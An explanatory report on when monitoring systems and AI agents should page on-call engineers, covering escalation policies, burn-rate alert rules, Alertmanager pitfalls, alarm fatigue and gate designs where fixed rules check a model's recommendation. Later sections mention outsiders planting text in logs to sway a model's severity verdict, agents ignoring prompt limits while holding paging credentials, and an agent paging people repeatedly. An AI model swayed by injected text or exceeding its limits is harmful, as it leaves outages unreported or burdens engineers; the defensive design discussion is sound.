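# When automated operations should page a person: notification gates, escalation thresholds and AI agents that act on alerts

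## How an alert becomes a page, and what a gate decides

Companies need their online services to work at night, but few pay people to watch them, so they use monitoring software. The software takes measurements from the running system and compares them with limits that engineers have set. When a measurement crosses a limit, the software can phone the on-call engineer, the person whose turn it is to answer. An urgent notification like this, whether a phone call, text or push message, is called a page, after the pocket pagers that once received them.

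Most of what monitoring software detects does not justify a phone call. A set of rules therefore determines whether to notify a person about a detected condition, whom to notify, and how urgently. Vendors sell such rules under several names, but this report calls any such set a "notification gate". For a long time, people wrote every rule in the gate and did most of the work that followed a page. Companies now give parts of both jobs to AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools such as log search, messaging or commands on live systems. An agent may read the alert, look for the cause, and decide whether to page someone.

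### One fault in an online shop

Placing an order at Zalando, the Berlin fashion retailer, involves 60 or more separate small programs, according to Mineiro (2020), who wrote *Are We All on the Same Page?* as the company's head of site reliability engineering (the discipline of keeping services running). One of these programs, the accounting service, updates the customer's account. Suppose it fails at two in the morning.

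The fault shows up first in a metric, a number that monitoring software collects over time. The useful metric here is the share of "place order" operations that succeed, counted where the website calls the checkout service, because that is close to what the customer experiences. Mineiro's example has a target of 99.9%. An alert rule watches the metric. *AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) lists four parts of such a rule: a query that picks the data, a condition, a timing (how often the software checks and how long the condition must hold), and some notes for whoever responds. The shop's rule might check every minute and require the success rate to stay below 99.9% for five minutes. After those five minutes, the software generates an alert, a message that the measurements have met the condition.

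Sources use the word "alert" differently. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of the company's book on site reliability engineering, reserves it for notifications meant for a human reader. *Alerting Principles*, from PagerDuty, which sells paging software, reserves it for things a human must act on. The wider sense in *AlertGuardian* is more convenient, because an alert then exists as soon as the condition holds, whether or not anyone is notified.

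Zalando built a gate to work out which team to page, because one fault trips many alert rules. If every service had its own paging alert, a broken accounting service would set off dozens or hundreds of them. If only the checkout alert paged anyone, the checkout team would be paged for every failure in the services behind it. The gate uses traces, which are records of single orders as they pass from service to service. It starts at the failed "place order" step, checks the steps it triggered, follows any marked with an error, and repeats. "Place order" leads to "accept order" in the order service, then to "update account" in the accounting service, where there is nothing further to follow, so the gate pages only the accounting team. If several branches carry errors, the program scores them over more traces and at worst pages more than one team.

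An engineer on the accounting team now acknowledges the page, which tells the paging system that somebody is working on the problem and stops it from calling other people. The problem is an incident, meaning an actual or suspected fault that people handle under a response process. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, divide that process at Microsoft into detection, triage (finding the responsible team), diagnosis and mitigation. Recent changes are a natural place to look first, since Google's *Introduction* to the same book attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system. Mitigation stops the harm before anyone has fully repaired the cause, for instance by undoing last evening's release. The type of fix can therefore differ from the type of cause. Code bugs account for 21.5% of the generative-AI incidents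 that Chen and colleagues studied in depth, but code changes make up only 7.6% of the fixes.

### What the gate can do with an alert

A gate usually has four outcomes available: discard the alert, record it, open a ticket, or page someone.

Neither discarding an alert nor recording it notifies anyone, but engineers can only review it later if it was recorded. In PagerDuty's *Event Orchestration*, a dropped event leaves no data, while a suppressed alert stays in a table where engineers can find it when they reconstruct what happened. A ticket is an entry in a work queue, which Google reserves for cases where a person must act but can take a few days without causing damage. A page is for cases that cannot wait.

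PagerDuty gives an example for each degree of urgency. A successful deployment goes into the record. A security certificate that expires in a week produces a low-priority alert. A disk that will be full in 48 hours justifies a page during business hours only. A service that is failing 75% of its requests, and that automation cannot fix, justifies a page at any hour.

The gate can also delay an alert, as PagerDuty's rules do when they hold one for a set number of seconds before it triggers an incident. This gives a temporary fault time to clear. It is the simplest way to keep monitoring, which means collecting more evidence without notifying anyone yet.

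Many gates use severity, a grade for how much harm the condition does. PagerDuty's *Severity Levels* run from SEV-1, a critical failure that calls for executives and a public notice, to SEV-5, a cosmetic bug that gets a ticket. A SEV-3, such as a partial loss of function, triggers a high-urgency page to the team that owns the service. Rules based on severity can silence alerts by mistake. In PagerDuty's rule language, the condition "severity does not equal critical" also matches events that have no severity field. A rule meant to suppress everything below critical will therefore silence those events too, unless the engineer adds a second condition.

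### When nobody answers

An escalation policy is an ordered list of people to page, with a time limit for each to respond before the system tries the next. In the process that PagerDuty's *Escalation Policy Basics* describes, the system notifies the first person immediately and starts a timer. An acknowledgment stops the process; otherwise, when the timer runs out, the system notifies the next person and starts a new timer. The policy can repeat up to nine times. After that, the incident stays with the last person on the list, and the system sends nothing more once it has tried all of that person's contact methods.

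At GitLab, which makes a platform for software developers, *On-Call Processes and Policies* gives the support engineer 10 minutes to respond to a customer emergency before the alert goes to the support manager on call. After another 5 minutes, it also goes to senior support leaders in all three world regions. PagerDuty's product has a default timeout of 30 minutes, but *Being On-Call*, the company's guide for its own staff, recommends 5, on the reasoning that someone who cannot acknowledge an alert within 5 minutes is probably in no position to help. Some policies send a chat message before paging anyone. The default path in GitLab's *Duo / AI Powered Tier 2 SME Escalations*, the plan for reaching experts on its AI features, pages people 5 minutes after the message if the priority is high, or 15 minutes after if it is low.

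The right timeout depends on how much downtime the service is allowed. Google's *Being On-Call* gives the example of a service that must be available 99.99% of the time, which allows about 13 minutes of downtime a quarter. If an alert fires only after five minutes of failure and the engineer takes another five to acknowledge the page, ten of those minutes are gone before anyone has looked at a log. With a 30-minute timeout, one unanswered page can use up more than two quarters' allowed downtime.

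"Escalate" can mean that an alert moves to the next person automatically when a timer runs out, or that a responder passes the incident to someone more senior or better informed. Atlassian's *What is an escalation policy?* separates the two. At GitLab, both lead to the incident manager. According to GitLab's *Incident Management*, the manager receives pages that the on-call engineer has not answered, and the engineer also calls the manager in when the runbooks (written instructions for known problems) prove insufficient. The manager gets the engineer's findings and a decision to make when called in, but learns only that nobody picked up when a page goes unanswered. Automatic escalation takes no judgement. PagerDuty's motto for its staff, "Never hesitate to escalate", is about the second kind, in which a responder hands over a decision, and so is the question of when an AI agent should escalate.

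### False pages and missed pages

A gate can fail by paging a person for something that did not need one (a false page) or by not reaching anyone in time about something that did (a missed page). The corresponding measures for alert rules in Google's *Alerting on SLOs* are precision, the proportion of alerts that correspond to a significant event, and recall, the proportion of significant events that the rules detect.

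For a given rule, reducing one error tends to increase the other. One Microsoft monitor that Chen and colleagues reproduce raises a high-severity incident when more than 4% of a service's calls have failed over the past 60 minutes. With steady traffic and no earlier errors, a total outage crosses that threshold after about two and a half minutes. A fault that breaks 10% of calls takes 24 minutes, and one that breaks 3% never crosses it. If the threshold is lowered to 1%, the total outage trips the rule after 36 seconds, the 10% fault after 6 minutes, and the 3% fault after 20. But a total outage that lasts 40 seconds and resolves itself also trips the rule and can wake someone. Returning the threshold to 4% would prevent that page, but pages for the larger faults would come later and the 3% fault would never trigger one. Engineers have found rules that balance the two errors better than a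 single threshold does, including burn-rate alerts, which fire according to how fast errors use up the permitted total.

People stop reading pages when too many are false, so a company that accepts many false pages to avoid missing a failure may miss it anyway. Yu and colleagues examined nine days of alerts from more than 200 systems at a large internet company and found that over 70% of the systems each averaged at least 200 alerts a minute, or 288,000 a day. Some systems produced tens of thousands of alerts daily without any failure. Many alerts came from thresholds so low that normal fluctuations crossed them, and others came from harmless events such as a scheduled nightly restart.

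Google reports that the team running Bigtable, one of its storage systems, received huge numbers of emails when performance neared its limit and pages when it passed it. Engineers spent so long sorting through them that they often missed the problems that affected users. The team temporarily loosened the performance target and switched off the email alerts, which gave them time to fix the underlying faults. Past a certain volume, false pages cause engineers to miss real problems, and a stricter gate can reduce both. Google sets a ceiling of two incidents per 12-hour shift because an incident takes about six hours of work on average, including follow-up.

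Poor measurement also increases both missed pages and false alarms. In Microsoft's generative-AI services, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services, and the false-alarm rate was 11.0%, compared with 3.8%. A human report is only a rough sign of a missed page, since an engineer may have noticed the problem before the monitor did. Chen and colleagues point out that nearly half of these generative-AI services were still in development or preview, and that many of their monitors were adapted from ones for other kinds of software. Error rates usually don't count a language model's fluent but wrong answers, so no threshold on the error rate will catch them.

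### Telling people and changing things

A notification gate controls who is told, while an approval gate requires a person to agree before an agent alters something. *Earning the Right to Act*, from the online legal services company LegalZoom, gives an example in which an agent finds an error in a customer's record, drafts the correction, and posts it in a chat thread with Approve and Reject buttons.

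Guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, separates notification from approval by sorting agent actions into three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead unattended. Medium-risk actions go ahead while an operator is made aware of them, but the process gives the operator no veto. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit approval. According to Microsoft's *Run modes*, which documents an operations agent for its Azure cloud, actions such as sending emails or posting to a chat channel proceed on the agent's own reasoning unless the customer adds separate controls. A company can therefore require permission before the agent restarts a server and still leave it free to message the whole department.

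The two gates also depend on each other, because a request for approval is itself a notification. If an agent has the right fix ready at three in the morning but posts the request in a channel that nobody reads before nine, the shop stays down for six hours even though the approval gate worked as designed.

### Where an agent can stand

Google holds that an alert that needs only a robotic response should not page anyone. Companies were automating such responses before language models existed, with scripts that clear a full disk or restart a stuck program. An agent can also investigate cases that no script covers by reading the logs, comparing them with recent releases and proposing a cause. LeadDev's *Orchestrate a team of agents to reduce on-call burden* (2026) divides the pipeline into five jobs that an agent could take: detecting, triaging, routing, fixing and reporting. How much harm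 an agent's mistake can do depends on where in the pipeline it works.

An agent that handles alerts before anyone is paged is part of the notification gate. If it wrongly dismisses an alert, no one is paged and no one is awake to notice. Google's advice, which predates today's agents, was to keep any rule that leads to a page very simple and robust, and to avoid "magic" systems that learn thresholds or infer causes. Yu and colleagues keep the language model out of the first filter because it would be too slow and expensive for so many alerts. They use a small statistical model there, and the language model summarises the alerts that pass the filter.

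An agent that runs alongside the page starts investigating while the engineer's phone rings. A wrong diagnosis can mislead the engineer, but she is awake and can check for herself. If the agent is also allowed to change the system, it needs an approval gate or a short list of safe actions.

After the page, an agent can write up the incident or propose better alert rules. Yu and colleagues built a system that revises alert rules offline by removing duplicates and adjusting thresholds. It produced 1,174 revised rules, and the company's engineers accepted 375 of them. Each revised rule should go through its own approval gate because it changes the notification gate, and therefore who gets paged, even though it doesn't alter customer data or restart a server.

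## Fixed rules: Google's burn-rate alerts and Prometheus Alertmanager

A notification gate can use fixed rules instead of AI. Google's Site Reliability Workbook gives paging rules that are only a few lines long, written in the syntax of Prometheus, an open-source monitoring system. Prometheus checks the rules and sends any alerts to a companion program, Alertmanager, which determines whom to notify and when. Engineers choose every threshold, delay and destination in advance, so they can reconstruct why a page did or did not go out.

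### Error budgets and burn rates

A service-level objective (SLO) is a target for the share of events that must succeed over some period. The online shop could aim for 99.9% of orders to succeed over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, the failures the company has agreed to tolerate. If customers place a million orders in 30 days, 1,000 may fail. With steady traffic, a total outage would use up the whole budget in 43 minutes.

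The burn rate measures how fast a service is spending its budget:

burn rate = observed error rate ÷ allowed error rate

At a burn rate of 1, the shop's error rate is 0.1% and the budget lasts 30 days. At a burn rate of 2, the budget lasts 15 days. A fault uses a share of the budget equal to its burn rate multiplied by its duration in days, divided by 30.

Google recommends paging someone when a service uses 2% of its 30-day error budget in one hour or 5% in six hours, and opening a ticket when it uses 10% in three days. Multiplying each percentage by the number of such windows in 30 days gives the burn-rate threshold: 0.02 × 720 = 14.4 for one hour, 0.05 × 120 = 6 for six hours, and 0.1 × 10 = 1 for three days. Google's full version adds a second ticket rule that covers 24 hours.

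| Long window | Budget spent | Burn rate | Error rate at a 99.9% target | Short window | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2% | 14.4 | 1.44% | 5 minutes | page |
| 6 hours | 5% | 6 | 0.6% | 30 minutes | page |
| 24 hours | 10% | 3 | 0.3% | 2 hours | ticket |
| 3 days | 10% | 1 | 0.1% | 6 hours | ticket |

Google offers these percentages as starting points and says that the right numbers depend on the service and on how many pages the team already gets. Splunk's *Burn rate alerts* lists the same paging thresholds for its monitoring product. In *Alerting on SLOs like Pros*, engineers at the music service SoundCloud recommend Google's chapter but warn that blindly copying a giant "could go horribly wrong".

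A single rule can miss faults that exhaust the budget, though it would be simpler. In Google's example, a rule pages when 5% of the month's budget is used in an hour, which takes a burn rate of 36. A fault with a burn rate of 35 never triggers that rule, yet it exhausts the budget in less than 21 hours.

The shop's original rule, which required the success rate to stay below 99.9% for five minutes, has a different flaw, because any momentary recovery resets the timer. In one of Google's examples, a service fails completely for five minutes out of every ten, and a rule with a ten-minute timer never fires, although each failure uses almost 12% of the budget. The timer is also the same length however severe the fault is. With a one-hour timer, a total outage uses 140% of the budget before anyone is alerted.

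### How long the gate waits

Prometheus compares each threshold with the average error rate over the rule's window. When a fault starts after a period without errors, the average climbs gradually, and the delay is easy to work out:

time to alert = window × threshold error rate ÷ actual error rate

In a total outage, the one-hour rule fires after about 52 seconds (60 minutes × 1.44 ÷ 100). The same calculation, which ignores the time between measurements, gives the delays for smaller faults.

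| Error rate | First notification | Delay | Budget spent by then | Time until the budget runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | page | 52 seconds | 2% | 42 minutes |
| 10% | page | 8.6 minutes | 2% | 7 hours |
| 1% | page | 3.6 hours | 5% | 2.9 days |
| 0.5% | ticket | 14.4 hours | 10% | 5.4 days |
| 0.05% | none | – | – | it lasts the full 30 days |

This is already a policy for when to escalate and when to keep monitoring. The gate waits until a fault has used a set share of the budget, so it waits less when the fault is worse. A steady 0.5% error rate never pages anyone because it stays below both paging thresholds, 1.44% and 0.6%. It opens a ticket after 14.4 hours, which leaves the team more than five days to act before the budget runs out. Google Cloud's *Alerting on budget burn rate* also treats such a slow burn as not yet serious.

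That works only if someone reads the tickets. None of the four rules turns an old ticket into a page, even when the budget runs out on the sixth day.

### Why there is a second window

An alert based only on a one-hour average keeps firing long after a fault has ended. Google gives the example of a service that has 15% errors for ten minutes. The one-hour average crosses the threshold after about five minutes and stays above it for about an hour after the errors stop. Google therefore adds a second window one twelfth as long, in this case five minutes, and requires both averages to be over the threshold. The five-minute average drops below the threshold within five minutes of recovery, which stops the alert.

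The short window also prevents some late pages. Suppose the shop fails completely for 50 seconds, slightly too short to trigger the alert, and then settles at a 0.1% error rate, which its target allows. Those later errors push the one-hour average over 1.44% about half an hour after the outage. A rule with only the long window would page an engineer at that point, even though the outage is over. Requiring both windows prevents the page because the five-minute average is only 0.1%.

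### Services that the thresholds do not suit

Burn rates need enough traffic to be meaningful. If a service gets ten requests an hour, one failure makes that hour's error rate 10%. That is a burn rate of 100 (Google's text has 1,000, apparently a slip), which uses 13.9% of the monthly budget and is enough to page someone. Google suggests sending artificial requests or pooling several small services, but both can hide a fault. The artificial requests may succeed while customers' requests fail, and one small service can fail completely without changing the pooled error rate much.

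The rules also work poorly for very low and very high targets. With a target of 90%, a total outage has a burn rate of only 10, so the one-hour rule can never fire, and the first page comes from the six-hour rule after 3.6 hours. With a target of 99.999%, a total outage uses up the month's budget in 26 seconds, too fast for anyone to respond. For services with such high targets, Google advises making total outages very unlikely, for instance by releasing each change to 1% of users first.

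### From alert to phone: Alertmanager

After a rule fires, Alertmanager processes the alert in several steps. Each step reduces noise but can also suppress a page that somebody needed.

Alertmanager first routes each alert by its labels, which are name-value pairs such as "team=frontend". It compares them with a routing tree, a set of nested conditions that lead to receivers (named destinations, such as a pager or a mailbox). According to Prometheus' *Configuration*, it takes the first branch that matches and stops there, unless the engineer has marked that branch "continue". An alert that matches no branch goes to the default receiver. In the example configuration, database alerts go to the database team's pager and alerts labelled "team=frontend" go to the frontend team's. An alert that fits both reaches only the database team, because the database branch comes first.

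If someone misspells a label, the alert can go to the default receiver, which may be a mailbox that nobody reads. A receiver can also have only a name, since every notification method is optional, and alerts sent to it reach no one. A syntax check will not reveal either problem because both configurations are valid, but sending a test alert down each route and checking that a phone rings would.

Muting alerts by time of day can also block a page by mistake. In the same example configuration, one branch sends an in-house service's alerts to the developers' pager but mutes them at night and on holidays. The next branch sends those alerts to the on-call pager at those times. Alerts reach the second branch because the first is marked "continue". If an engineer deletes that line, Alertmanager stops at the muted branch and sends no page for a night-time alert.

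The second step is grouping. Prometheus' *Alertmanager* describes a network failure that cuts half the copies of a service off from their database. Hundreds of alerts arrive, and Alertmanager combines those with the same cluster and alert name into one notification. But two unrelated faults can share those labels. The second then appears as an extra line in an update about the first, and an engineer already busy with the first may overlook it.

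By default, Alertmanager waits 30 seconds after the first alert in a new group before it sends a notification. This delays the page for the shop's total outage from about 52 seconds to about 82. If the alert clears during the wait, no notification goes out, so a fault that repeatedly appears for 20 seconds and clears may never page anyone. Burn-rate alerts are less likely to be missed this way because their averages usually stay high for a few minutes.

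Inhibition mutes some alerts while another is active. If a cluster is unreachable, for example, nobody needs a separate page for each service on it. The engineer lists the labels that must be equal in both alerts, such as the cluster name. However, Alertmanager treats a missing label as an empty value, so two alerts that both lack a cluster name count as equal, and one can mute the other even if they are unrelated. An active alert can also mute others whether or not anybody has received it. Grafana, which makes monitoring dashboards, warns that careless inhibition rules can "silently suppress alerts" and recommends other methods for most cases.

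A silence mutes all alerts that match certain labels for a set time, typically during planned work. An engineer who silences the accounting service for an upgrade and enters eight hours instead of one will also mute alerts about any real failure that evening.

Alertmanager's last step is to repeat the notification, by default after four hours if nothing in the group has changed. A paging product's escalation policy will have tried to reach other people long before then. But if the notification went to a chat channel and nobody saw it, a total outage can continue for four hours before the second message, using more than five times the shop's monthly error budget.

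Alertmanager can also limit how many alerts with the same name are active at once. Once the limit is reached, it drops new ones and counts them in a metric. This protects receivers from a flood of alerts, but the dropped alerts may include the only one from a machine that has just failed.

### What noisy alerts do to the people who receive them

In *Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2022) analysed more than 4 million alerts from 2,010 alert rules over two years at Huawei Cloud, and surveyed 18 on-call engineers. They defined an alert storm as more than 100 alerts from one region in an hour. Storms occurred weekly or even daily, and 17 of the 18 engineers said storms greatly fatigued them. In one five-hour storm of 2,751 alerts, a single rule at the lowest severity produced about 30% of the total.

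Engineers respond by writing rules that block the noisy alerts. Yang and colleagues point out that outdated blocking rules are hard to detect, so a rule that once made sense may now hide a real fault. The survey collected engineers' own accounts of their fatigue but did not measure their response times.

*Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of software incident reports, includes two cases in which people missed a real signal. In one, unrelated errors from other systems obscured the signal and delayed its detection. In the other, someone dismissed the signal as "a transient issue that would resolve itself".

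Researchers have measured responses more closely in hospitals, where bedside monitors also sound an alarm when a reading crosses a limit. Christopher Bonafide of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia and his colleagues analysed 551 hours of video of 38 nurses and 100 patients on a children's ward. Becker's Hospital Review's *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms* reports that only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that it was 1.2 minutes when the alarm indicated a potentially lethal heart rhythm, and that response times rose by 15% with each hour of a nurse's shift. The nurses had apparently learned which types of alarm could wait. That is sensible when so few need action, but an emergency with an ordinary-sounding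 alarm may wait ten minutes.

Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019) describes a later study in another paediatric unit, where nurses did not respond to 67% of alarms. They often judged that no further assessment was necessary, so many of them may have been right not to respond. But in *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, an interview study of intensive-care nurses, one nurse described a colleague who missed a sudden drop in a patient's blood pressure because the alarm had been silenced. The patient survived, but recovered less well than the staff had hoped.

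Many alarms are also very short. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* recorded 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, and 87% of them lasted 30 seconds or less. A wait like Alertmanager's default would have removed most of the alarms, including any brief ones that mattered.

It is less certain that people become desensitized to an alert over time. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined how 112 primary-care clinicians responded to more than 1.2 million on-screen reminders. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10% less likely for each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats. But acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months, and clinicians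 with more patients did not accept fewer reminders.

These correlations come from a clinic, and an on-call engineer phoned at night is in a different position from a doctor who clicks away a message, so I would not apply the percentages to on-call work. The pattern still suggests that a team should first reduce simultaneous and repeated alerts, which is what grouping and inhibition are for.

### What fixed rules cannot do

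A fixed rule uses only the measurements and labels that engineers have given it, so a rule based on error rates usually misses invalid output from a language model. Such output was the main symptom in 14.5% of the severe generative-AI incidents that Chen and colleagues studied.

An average error rate can also hide which customers are affected. A 0.5% error rate might mean that one order in 200 fails at random, and most customers can try again, or that every order from one small country fails. The burn-rate rules open the same ticket after 14.4 hours in both cases. An engineer can add a separate rule for each country, but only if she thinks of it beforehand.

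In *Intelligent Monitoring Framework for Cloud Services*, Srinivas, Husain and colleagues (2024) studied 30,920 monitors across 791 Microsoft services. They call threshold setting "more of an art than an exact science" and describe how teams create monitors by trial and error, sometimes adding one only after an incident has exposed the gap. This process also produces redundant monitors, which create noise.

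Burn-rate rules also measure the harm a fault has done, which is only a rough guide to whether a person is needed. Of the severe incidents in Chen and colleagues' sample, 19.7% ended without anyone fixing them, for instance because the software retried until it succeeded. A burn-rate rule would still page for any of these that spent enough of the error budget. An engineer might know that a supplier has already announced a repair, and a language model might find the announcement, but a fixed rule can use that news only if someone has first turned it into a label or a silence.

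Finally, the rules do not change when the system does. One system at the company that Yu and colleagues studied had 59,607 active alert rules. Engineers there often assumed that a rule, once written, would stay valid indefinitely, and they were usually too busy with live incidents to revise it.

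## A gate that checks a model's recommendation before anyone is paged

A language model can use evidence that a fixed rule misses, but it can also misread that evidence and return a wrong answer with high confidence. Some designs therefore let a model classify each event, while fixed rules decide whether the classification justifies a page. *How to Safely Deploy Autonomous AI Agents in Production*, an article on Techstrong.ai, proposes such a design step by step but reports no tests of it.

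### From event to page

The software first normalises the event by putting it into the same fields whatever system it came from. The fields include the source, the environment (production, staging or development), the service, an error signature (a short label for the type of error), the estimated impact, and pointers to the relevant logs.

The model then returns a record in JSON, a text format that programs can read. The record gives a severity (low, medium, high or sev1), a confidence between 0 and 1, and the team to notify. It also states whether the event needs a ticket, a page or a major-incident call, which brings senior responders together. A program rejects any malformed record and checks the rest against fixed conditions.

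| Action | Severity | Confidence | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a ticket | any | at least 0.70 | the event is in production |
| Page someone | high or sev1 | at least 0.80 | the page limit has not been reached |
| Start a major-incident call | sev1 | at least 0.85 | two independent signals confirm the impact |

An event that does not meet the conditions goes to human review. The software logs the event, the model's output, the policy decision and the action under one identifier, so that engineers can later work out why someone was or was not paged. The article does not derive its thresholds, and a stated confidence of 0.80 means little until a team has checked how often the model is right at that level.

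These conditions are minimum requirements for paging someone. They protect engineers from false pages by blocking some that the model recommends, but they do little about missed pages because they cannot trigger a page that the model didn't recommend. If the model mistakes an outage for planned maintenance and returns "low", nobody is paged.

### Conditions that force a page

To prevent that, a gate needs to page a person under some conditions whatever the model returns. Software must be able to check these conditions without the model, using measurements, timers and records of what an agent has done.

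Customer impact is the clearest of them. The shop already has a burn-rate rule for failed orders, and the gate should page someone when that rule fires at the paging threshold.

Possible data loss or a security breach should also force a page, because the damage can grow or become permanent while the error rate looks normal. The trigger might be a failed integrity check or an alert from a security tool. Payyappilly proposes a similar rule in *The Human-in-the-Loop SRE* for regulated systems, such as those that hold payment-card or health data. Under that rule, a person must decide on any change, even if the agent is 99% confident.

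A failed repair is another reason to page someone. At the most autonomous level of Payyappilly's scheme, software repairs well-understood faults and notifies someone only if a check afterwards fails. A failed repair suggests that the diagnosis was wrong, and every further attempt takes time. The gate should count the attempts itself, since the agent may not report them all.

Finally, the gate needs a time limit. Payyappilly's policy passes an unanswered approval request to the on-call engineer after 10 minutes. A similar limit on investigations would stop an agent from postponing a page indefinitely while it keeps finding more to check.

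The algorithm below adds these forcing conditions to the article's thresholds for tickets and pages. The 10-minute timer comes from Payyappilly, and the 60-second limit is only an example.

```
Run for each new event, and again when a timer runs out
or a mitigation attempt ends:

1. Put the event into the standard fields and log it.
2. If a forcing condition holds:
     - if a page about that condition is already open,
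       add the event to its incident;
     - otherwise page the on-call engineer.
     Go to 6.
3. If the event repeats an open incident, add it to that
   incident. Go to 6.
4. Ask the model for a record. If no valid record arrives
   within 60 seconds, do what the alert rule specifies
   (page or ticket). Go to 6.
5. If severity is high or sev1:
     - confidence >= 0.80 and page limit not reached: page;
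     - otherwise: send to review and start a 10-minute timer,
       which stops if the condition clears or a person replies.
   If severity is low or medium:
     - confidence >= 0.70 and in production: open a ticket;
     - otherwise: send to review in working hours.
6. Log the decision, the reason and the result.
```

### Three events at the online shop

Suppose the accounting service breaks at 02:00 and 40% of orders fail. The one-hour burn-rate rule fires about two minutes later. That is a forcing condition, so the gate pages the on-call engineer at step 2, before the model has seen the event. The model can still investigate and add its findings to the incident. The article's gate would have paged the engineer only if the model had returned "high" or "sev1" with a confidence of at least 0.80.

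On another night, the accounting service's response times double at 03:00, but no orders fail. The model finds a recent release that might explain the change and returns "high" with a confidence of 0.55. The article's gate sends no page and opens no ticket, because both require higher confidence. The event goes to human review, but the article does not specify who reviews it or how soon, so the events with the lowest confidence scores may wait until morning.

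The extended algorithm starts a timer instead. The agent keeps monitoring, and if response times return to normal within 10 minutes, nobody is paged. Otherwise the on-call engineer gets a page at 03:10, possibly for something harmless. A team that gets too many pages this way can lengthen the timer or count repetitions. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (Huynh, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a watchlist for low-risk security events, where repeated activity adds strikes and can trigger escalation.

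The third event is a duplicate. During the 02:00 outage, the order service raises its own alert at 02:06 with the same error signature as the open incident. Step 3 adds it to that incident and pages nobody. But signatures can match even when the faults are different. If the 02:06 event showed that some customers had been charged twice, it would need a new page. The algorithm therefore checks the forcing conditions before it looks for duplicates.

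Huynh and colleagues' system detects duplicates by giving each alert document a unique identifier and skipping any it has already processed. This prevents double handling after a restart, but it does not catch two services reporting the same fault, because each produces its own document. To catch those duplicates, the gate has to compare signatures within a time window, as the Techstrong.ai article suggests.

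### Why the rules run outside the model

If a team writes all these conditions into the model's prompt and lets the model page people directly, it will probably follow them most of the time, but its credentials for the paging system still let it send a page that the prompt forbids. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that a warning in a prompt removes none of an agent's capabilities, and that a review which records a rejection has no effect unless it is connected to the point where the action happens. In the classify-then-authorise design, that point is the program that holds the paging credentials.

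The model also reads text that nobody has verified. Log messages can be out of date or wrong, and an outsider who can get text into a log may influence the model's answer. The gate accepts only a few fields with fixed values, so misleading text can at worst change which values the model chooses. It could still turn a "high" into a "low", which is another reason to base the forcing conditions on measurements that the model does not produce.

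Dismissing an alert needs particular care. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a system for security alerts in which a model gives the final verdict. According to the model's prompt, a verdict of "false positive" closes the alert, possibly without further human review, so the evidence for it should either explain the activity as harmless or show that the alert contains no sign of an attack. This standard is sensible, but it is an instruction in a prompt, and the model may not follow it.

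Code can enforce part of such a standard. *ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) describes an agent that investigates faults in Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. An automated check rejects the agent's final report if it lacks a minimum set of evidence. For a program that keeps crashing, the agent must have retrieved both the program's current state and its logs. The check blocks diagnoses made without this evidence, but it cannot verify that the agent interpreted the evidence correctly.

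### When the model or the gate fails

The Techstrong.ai article recommends that the gate "fail closed", or block the action, if it cannot verify the agent's identity or the policy. This is usually safer for changes to a live system, since an agent that cannot prove it has permission should not restart a database. But if a gate for notifications fails closed, it blocks the page, so an expired credential could mean that nobody is paged about a real outage.

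If a check fails, the gate should block changes but hand notifications over to a simpler rule. Huynh and colleagues' system is built so that a model failure cannot affect the basic decision. Fixed rules set the severity and choose the response before the model runs, and the model only adds advice. If the model times out or returns something unusable, the software substitutes prewritten text.

A slow model can be as harmful as a broken one. Huynh and colleagues sent eight alerts at once to a model that could handle one request at a time, on a single computer. The batch took 307 seconds, and alerts waited up to 118 seconds for their turn. A company with more computing power would do better, but a large outage can produce hundreds of alerts within minutes, so the queue is longest when a page is most urgent. The algorithm therefore checks for customer impact before it calls the model.

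The gate can also crash, perhaps because it runs in the same data centre as the failed shop. The most serious alerts therefore need a second route to the pager that bypasses the gate, such as a burn-rate rule connected directly to Alertmanager. An outside service can page someone when the gate stops sending a regular signal. These backups will cause some false pages when the gate fails and the shop is fine, but a broken gate needs an engineer's attention anyway.

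After a crash, the software may not know whether its last action succeeded. If that action was a firewall change, Huynh and colleagues' system checks whether the new rule exists instead of repeating the change, and holds the incident for a person if it cannot tell. But if the software cannot tell whether a page went out, it should send it again, because a second phone call does much less harm than no call.

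### Limits on how often an agent may page

An agent with access to a pager can also page people too often. tianpan.co's *The Agent Paged Me at 3 AM* describes an agent that pages an engineer, treats the lack of an acknowledgment as a new symptom, and pages again five minutes later with the engineer's manager added. Within 20 minutes it has paged several people about a temporary fault. The article attributes this and similar patterns to postmortems from the past year but names none, so it doesn't show how common these patterns are.

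It proposes limits on pages per service per hour, on messages per recipient per day, and on everything an agent sends to people in a day. The software would also keep a history for each recipient, since three messages that are reasonable separately may be too many for one person in an hour. When the agent reaches a limit, the tool would return an error the agent can read, and the agent would use a quieter route, such as a morning queue or a draft for a person to send. Without such a route, the limit would silently discard information that somebody may need.

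A page limit can cause missed pages too. In the Techstrong.ai gate, an agent that has used up its allowance on false alarms cannot page anyone about a real outage, so forced pages should not count towards the limit. Grouping related alerts, as Alertmanager does, reduces the number of pages while still reporting the fault.

tianpan.co also suggests that an agent should need a person's approval before it pages the same engineer twice in one incident. That is safe only if something else keeps trying when the engineer sleeps through the first call. The agent can send one page and leave the repeats to the paging product's escalation policy. A new forcing condition, such as possible data loss, should still produce a new page.

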